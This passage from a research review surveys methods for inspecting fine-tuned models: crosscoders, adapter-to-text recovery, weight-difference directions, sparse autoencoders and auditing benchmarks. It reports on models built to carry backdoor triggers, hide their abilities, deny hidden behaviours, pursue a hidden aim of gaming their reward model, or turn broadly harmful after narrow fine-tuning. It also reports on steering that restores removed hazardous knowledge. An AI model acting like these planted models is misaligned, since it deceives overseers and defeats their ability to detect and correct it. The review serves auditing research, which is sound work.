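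They tested the method on ten models that researchers had given a narrow quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. For each model, they took the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tuned model and added or subtracted their directions while the model wrote. They counted a success if at least one feature changed the behaviour as expected and the text that activated it most strongly matched the quirk.

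Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder that only reserved some features as shared succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four models with one setting. With another setting, the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four.

The perfect score includes a weak case, a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences with no obvious connection to them. Changing the relevant feature had weak and inconsistent effects on general questions, and clearer effects when the researchers asked directly about a favourite animal. Adding the feature to the original model increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, so "likes cats" would be too narrow a label for it.

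The baking example was much clearer. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake, and adding the feature made it agree. Adding one feature from the models trained on bad advice also made the original model give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues take this to mean that the feature's direction already existed in the original model but was normally inactive. If so, fine-tuning changed when the model used the feature and did not create it.

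Because the method looks for small differences, it might also find ones that don't exist. The researchers ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and the relative decoder norms for all the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out the crudest kind of false novelty, but the test is easy because the difference to rebuild between identical models is always zero, so the added term itself pushes the two sets of directions to match. A harder test would use two copies that had each trained a little further on different samples of the same ordinary text, which is closer to what an inspector of a continual learner would face.

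## Do components show people what a system relies on?

An inspector can often tell what fine-tuning was about from the changes it makes to a model's weights. It is harder to tell from these changes when a behaviour will appear or why, and the inspector can often learn as much by running the model and studying its answers. The inspector therefore needs to know both whether what a component shows is accurate and whether there was an easier way to learn it.

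### What a useful inspection must do

Suppose someone studies the components of the dog-counting network and concludes that it relies on collars. If they are right, the network should miss many dogs that aren't wearing one, and they can check this with new photographs.

Ablation can also test the conclusion. If the network relies on the supposed collar component, switching it off should lower the score on dogs with collars about as much as taking the collars off does. If the score barely moves, the component may respond to collars without the network relying on it.

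In a useful inspection, the inspector also reports how much remains unexplained. If missing collars account for 60 of every 100 overlooked dogs, something else causes the other 40, and an inspector who reports only the collars wrongly suggests that the explanation is complete.

The remaining test, which researchers skip most often, is to compare inspecting the components with simpler methods. Someone might notice that every dog wears a collar by looking through the training photographs for ten minutes, or by trying the network on a few hundred varied pictures. In either case, the inspector would learn nothing new from the components, however accurate they are.

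### Recovering written instructions from an adapter

People write short documents that tell a language model how to do a kind of work, such as reviewing code. To save space in the prompt, engineers can train an adapter that has the same effect as the document, but nobody can read the adapter. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the document from the adapter and its frozen model.

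They tested several methods on 37 documents. For each document, they made a fixed list of key instructions, and a language model judged whether the recovered document contained each instruction fully (one point), partly (half a point) or not at all. As a control, they repeated the test with an adapter made from a different document. A method that gets its information from the adapter should score close to zero on this control.

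| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most similar known document | 26.9% | – |
| Write from keywords and similar instructions found using the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Write from a learned summary of the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Let the adapted model write, with keywords and similar instructions | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Let the adapted model write, without other help | 38.7% | 1.5% |

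The learned summary scores 22.7% with the right adapter but almost the same in the control, which uses the wrong adapter, so it was producing instructions that would suit many documents. The best methods attach the adapter to its model and train a small second adapter that makes the combined model write the document.

For all 37 adapters, a network given only the weights picked the right document out of 237. This helps an inspector who has a copy of the document, but it doesn't help with a document that nobody has seen.

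The adapters were also very similar, with an average cosine of 0.88 between the weight changes for two different documents. After Swadha and colleagues subtracted the average adapter, only 11.6% of the squared length remained, and these remainders were no more alike than unrelated directions. The shared part therefore contains almost no information about any one document. One network generated all these adapters, so the shared part may come from that network rather than from anything the documents have in common.

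Even the best recovered documents need checking. About 39% of their content had no support in the original, and a reader who has only the recovered version can't tell which parts those are. The scores are also uncertain, since no person checked the labels. A second language model scored the best method at 61.5% instead of 43.7%, and the two models agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts.

A more serious limitation is that these adapters came from a network that had learned to store documents in them. Swadha and colleagues therefore made new adapters for 41 documents in a more usual way. The model answered about 240 requests per document with the document in its prompt, and the adapter learned to give the same answers without the document. These adapters provided 47% to 58% of the benefit of having the document, so they had learned much of the skill. But the writers recovered less than 2% of the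 instructions in the text, compared with 8.3% in a control with the wrong adapter. In a smaller experiment, a writer trained on 45 adapters of this kind recovered only about 7%.

### Learning more by running the model

For adapters that had learned only from answers, Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent run the model with and without the adapter, look for situations where its behavior differed, and write instructions based on those differences. This method doesn't require reading the weights.

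The main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The original model won 25.4% of new games, and the adapter raised this to 81.3%. The model won 58.1% when it was given the agent's written instructions instead of the adapter.

The controls suggest that this success may not have come from inspecting the adapter, since a capable agent can work out how to heat a mug without inspecting anything. When the agent studied an adapter for a different task, the model following its instructions still won 52.1% of games, and the difference from the result with the correct adapter could be due to chance. In another version, the agent could see how often its instructions led to a win and revise them. The model then won 65.3% of games when the agent had the adapter and 67.3% when it didn't.

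The adapter did help when nobody could have guessed its behaviour. One adapter converted software commands into configuration files using arbitrary conventions. Instructions from the right adapter gave exactly the right output for this task 21.2% of the time, while instructions from a wrong adapter never did. The researchers also trained two ALFWorld adapters to add a pointless step, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's instructions included the right step in 10 of 12 sessions and the wrong one in none.

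This is good evidence that comparing two versions of a model can uncover a hidden habit, but it isn't evidence for inspecting components. The agent worked only from what the models did and never used its two tools for looking at internal signals.

In a separate analysis, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's and translated the difference into words. The word "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the inventory habit, and 447th and 5,113th for two others. However, they chose which layer to report after seeing the results. Translating the weight changes in the same way was useless, because the words for the hidden steps also ranked first for an adapter with no hidden habit.

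Ablation roughly located the habit in the MLP blocks. The model kept the habit in 92% of games with only the changes to those blocks, and in 7% with only the changes to attention. An inspector could use ablation to find where the habit is stored, but would already need to know what the habit was.

### Making a model describe its own changes

A model can also help people inspect it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how its training changed it.

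They first made 4,760 small adapters, each of which taught a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. Its descriptions scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for a model with about four billion weights. A rival method, which put 20 ordinary questions to the model and had another language model guess the topic from the answers, scored 1.38.

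This result shows an advantage over simpler methods more clearly than most studies do. Ordinary questions don't include the code, so they don't prompt the model to mention basketball. When the questions did include the code, 20 of them worked about as well as the describing adapter, but a real inspector wouldn't know the code.

The method couldn't find the code either. Goel and colleagues trained another version to report the code's three digits, and it failed all 100 tests on each of five models. They suggest that finding the code may be harder in principle, since a model can recognise a code without being able to produce it. An inspector would therefore learn that the model has an unusual tendency to write about basketball, but couldn't predict when it would do so.

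The describing adapters also did poorly outside the task they were trained on. One trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news stories that a model had learned, and one trained on news scored 1.22 at naming hidden topics. A confident description of the wrong kind of change could mislead an inspector, who could not detect the mistake from the description alone. The inspector also could not check the description by switching off a component, because the method produces a sentence instead of a list of components.

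### Directions in the weight changes

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, extract components by subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeping the 20 strongest output directions of the change in each of two matrices per layer. They record the cosine between the running model's activations and each direction. If the cosines for one direction have always been between −0.1 and 0.2 and a new prompt gives 0.5, the method flags the prompt and extends the range to include 0.5.

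They tested it on models with backdoors, which drop their safety rules when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They report that the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, but their results include one set-up where it flagged only 66.67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were also common in ordinary text, and the method did much better when they repeated the test with other words. False alarms stayed below 1%.

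The method therefore makes a useful prediction without any examples of the trigger, an advantage over classifiers that need them. However, a flagged prompt extends the normal range, so the method would miss an identical prompt the next time. It also can't detect a backdoor until a prompt triggers it, so an inspector can't use it to search an idle model for backdoors.

The directions also affect the model's behaviour. One model had gone through training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. By changing its activations along these directions, Zhong and Raghunathan restored about 77% of its original score on a biology test and 39% on a cybersecurity test. Detection was weakest on this model, where the method flagged only 36% of answers about the removed topics.

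The researchers also used the directions to learn what companies had emphasised in fine-tuning three public models. A language model labelled each direction based on the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 labels mentioned emojis, compared with two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

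The prediction about Qwen was right, and it is one of the few cases where a label led to a successful test on new inputs. But going by the labels, OLMo should have used emojis slightly less often than Llama, and it used them about four times as often. Many other labels were too vague to test. Between 47% and 67% of each model's labels included the word "multilingual".

OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the labels with it. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled examples involved politics, but none of the directions did. They point out that a topic can appear in the training data without changing the model's behaviour. A missing label therefore doesn't show whether the topic was absent from the data, was present but had no effect, or changed the model in a way that the strongest directions don't capture.

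Weight arithmetic takes less computation and checks for a trait the inspector already has in mind. An engineer trains one copy of a model to flatter people and another to do the opposite, then subtracts the second set of weights from the first. If this gives the direction (3, 4), and later training changes the weights by (4, 3), the cosine between them is 0.96, a warning that the model is becoming more flattering. A change of (4, −3) would give a cosine of zero. Because the method produces a single number for a chosen trait, it can't reveal unexpected traits or show which prompts will bring the chosen one out.

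### Predicting from weights without explaining them

Some systems predict facts about an adapter from its weights but give the inspector no components to interpret. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to turn each adapter into a list of directions and strengths, which is the same whichever pair of thin matrices stores the adapter. A second network then takes that list as input.

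The method predicted adapters' scores on a set of school science questions with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points. It was only slightly better than guessing at identifying which emotions were expressed in the comments an adapter was trained on. It scored 61 on that task, on a measure where guessing gives 50 and a perfect score is 100. On the same measure, it scored 90 at identifying features of the faces in image-generation models' training images.

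Comparing raw weights sometimes worked better than using the system. When Han and colleagues used the system to find adapters trained on the same task, it scored 99 out of 100 on one set of science questions but only 25 on mathematics problems, where comparing raw weights scored 33. The system's accurate predictions of science scores may also depend on the adapters having been trained with the same recipe. If so, a simple measure such as the size of the change to the weights could show how well training went.

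*Weight Oracles* (2026) goes further by training language models to read raw weights. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), it reports up to 99% accuracy at predicting the outputs of small transformers, using code for some of the calculations. This is impressive, but anyone who has a small transformer's weights can run it to get the exact output.

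Researchers can easily pick out examples of readable components. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) shows directions in a reasoning adapter that respond to the word "Wait", to single-letter variables in mathematics, and to the numbers in the names of molecules. The paper calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they don't indicate how many of the other directions are as clear.

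### One feature behind several kinds of bad behaviour

Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general. For instance, a model that learns to give wrong advice about car repairs may start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in several areas and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that had become more active. One feature stood out across the fine-tuned models. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

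This is among the best evidence that a shared component can explain something, because the feature gives a reason why trainings on different subjects had such similar effects. Intervening on the feature in either direction also had the expected result. Kassem and colleagues' experiment with bad advice, in which adding one feature made an unaltered model give harmful answers, supports the same conclusion.

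However, other features contributed to the bad behaviour, so the toxic persona doesn't fully explain it. An engineer could have found out whether a model had gone wrong by asking it a few dozen questions. The toxic persona feature is most useful for explaining why the model went wrong and for suggesting what to monitor next time.

### When a decomposition helps for the wrong reason

A successful intervention doesn't always confirm what a component means. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, studied task vectors that are changes in activations, unlike the weight changes described so far. They ran a model on the same texts with and without information about the task, such as an instruction or a few examples, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding this vector to the model's activations can replace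 the instruction.

They split the vector into a part for recognising the task and a part for learning it. If the task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", recognising it means knowing that the answer should be one of these two words, and learning it means choosing the right one.

They found the two parts using the directions in the model's last layer that make each word more likely. Suppose these are (1, 1, 0) for "positive" and (−1, 1, 0) for "negative". Their sum, (0, 2, 0), makes both words more likely and represents recognition. Their difference, (2, 0, 0), makes "positive" more likely relative to "negative" and represents learning. The vector (1, 4, 3) is then 2 times the recognition direction, plus 0.5 times the learning direction, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 3). The actual calculation gives more weight to differences that affect the choice of label.

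Horiba and colleagues then searched for the amounts of the two parts that gave the highest accuracy, keeping the remainder fixed. On new examples, the best mixture beat the original vector in all 16 combinations of two Llama models, four tasks and two kinds of task information. On one task, a small model's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 79.6% with a vector made from an instruction, but only from 80.4% to 82.8% with a vector made from examples.

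The researchers repeated the search with two random directions in place of recognition and learning, and accuracy often improved again. Part of the gain therefore comes from adjusting two numbers to raise a score, whatever the directions represent. The recognition and learning directions did clearly better than the random ones for vectors made from instructions, but their lead was smaller for vectors made from examples. An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the two parts are what their names suggest.

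Adding each part separately is a better test. The recognition part made the model favour the label words over all other words but had little effect on which label word it chose, while the learning part changed that choice. But the researchers had built the parts from the directions that control those words, which explains some of this effect. They acknowledge that controlling the output doesn't show that they have isolated the processes the model uses to recognise and learn a task. The remainder, which the search never changed, has no interpretation.

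### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

If features from a sparse autoencoder show what a model represents, they should help people detect it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by training simple classifiers to recognise properties of text, some from the features and others from the raw activations. The features gave no consistent advantage, even in conditions that should favour good features, such as having few examples, mislabelled examples, or new text unlike the training text.

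Rare properties are particularly difficult to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan cite an earlier benchmark, AxBench, in which sparse autoencoders had an F1 score of 0.702 when half of the examples had the property and 0.239 when only 1% did. Much of that drop occurs because F1 depends on how common the property is. A detector that finds 70% of positive examples and wrongly flags 30% of the others has an F1 of 0.70 on a balanced set. When only 1% of examples are positive, the same error rates produce about 42 false alarms for every correct detection, and F1 falls to about 0.04. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the features are worse, but an inspector looking for a rare fault will still spend most of the time on false alarms.

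These comparisons test only whether features help detect something the inspector already knows to look for, since a classifier needs labelled examples. But the main promise of sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal something nobody thought to check. Testing that requires a model with a hidden fault and an investigator who doesn't know what the fault is.

### Searching for planted faults

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was then trained not to confess it. The investigator, an AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5), could chat with the model and use extra tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

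| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied beginnings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outputs, with a second language model producing a wide range of prompts. Without that second model, they did no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

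This is strong evidence against only one way of using the features. The investigator received lists of features that were active on 50 general questions, so the lists could miss a behaviour that appears only when someone mentions a certain country. The investigator was also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence. Sometimes it ignored a tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or saw the evidence but drew no conclusion. A more skilled investigator might learn more from the same features.

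Tools that look inside the model helped when it had learned its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour and had received the weaker training against confession. Success rose from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. The tools made little difference when the model had learned from example conversations, which is closer to how most models learn their behaviour.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Goel and colleagues' idea to a larger model, with much more varied training. Their adapter learned from hundreds of models with known behaviours, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful roles. They report that the investigator succeeded on 59% of runs with the adapter, using the same 56 models, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best other tool that looks inside the model. But Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their best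 tool, so the adapter's lead over testing outputs may be only about one percentage point.

The adapter is better at identifying a behaviour than at explaining it. In one test, models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. Summaries of the adapter's answers identified the willingness to comply in 57.8% of runs but never mentioned the cipher. In another test, a model had learned dozens of habits that all served a hidden aim of getting high scores from the system that rated its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits, compared with two for the model alone, but never mentioned the aim.

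### People as inspectors

In most of these studies, language models do the inspecting. The model with the hidden aim is a copy of one that people had investigated earlier. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*) asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the original. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the team that could only chat with it did not.

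That result supports giving inspectors more access, but it doesn't show that components made the difference. The successful teams could use a sparse autoencoder, test the model's behaviour and search its training data, and searching the data is one of the simpler methods that components need to outperform. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. A fairer experiment would give several teams the same data and the same time with the model, and give only half of them the components.

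People have also failed with a wide range of tools. In a 2025 auditing game, one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. Shenoy and colleagues recount that ten methods, including some that looked inside the models, all failed to identify them reliably. Their own adapter claimed a hidden ability in 33.0% of its answers about two of these models, and in 15.8% of its answers about models that weren't hiding any. That difference is a signal where there had been none, but an inspector who trusted a single answer would often accuse the wrong model.

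None of these studies inspected a continual learner, but one of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments suggests what might happen. When a model acquired a hidden behaviour after they had trained the introspection adapter, the adapter reported the behaviour in 22% to 26% of its answers. The figure fell to between 8% and 10% when the model already had the same behaviour during the adapter's training. An adapter trained partway through a continual learner's life might therefore be better at reporting what the system learned afterwards than what it had already learned.
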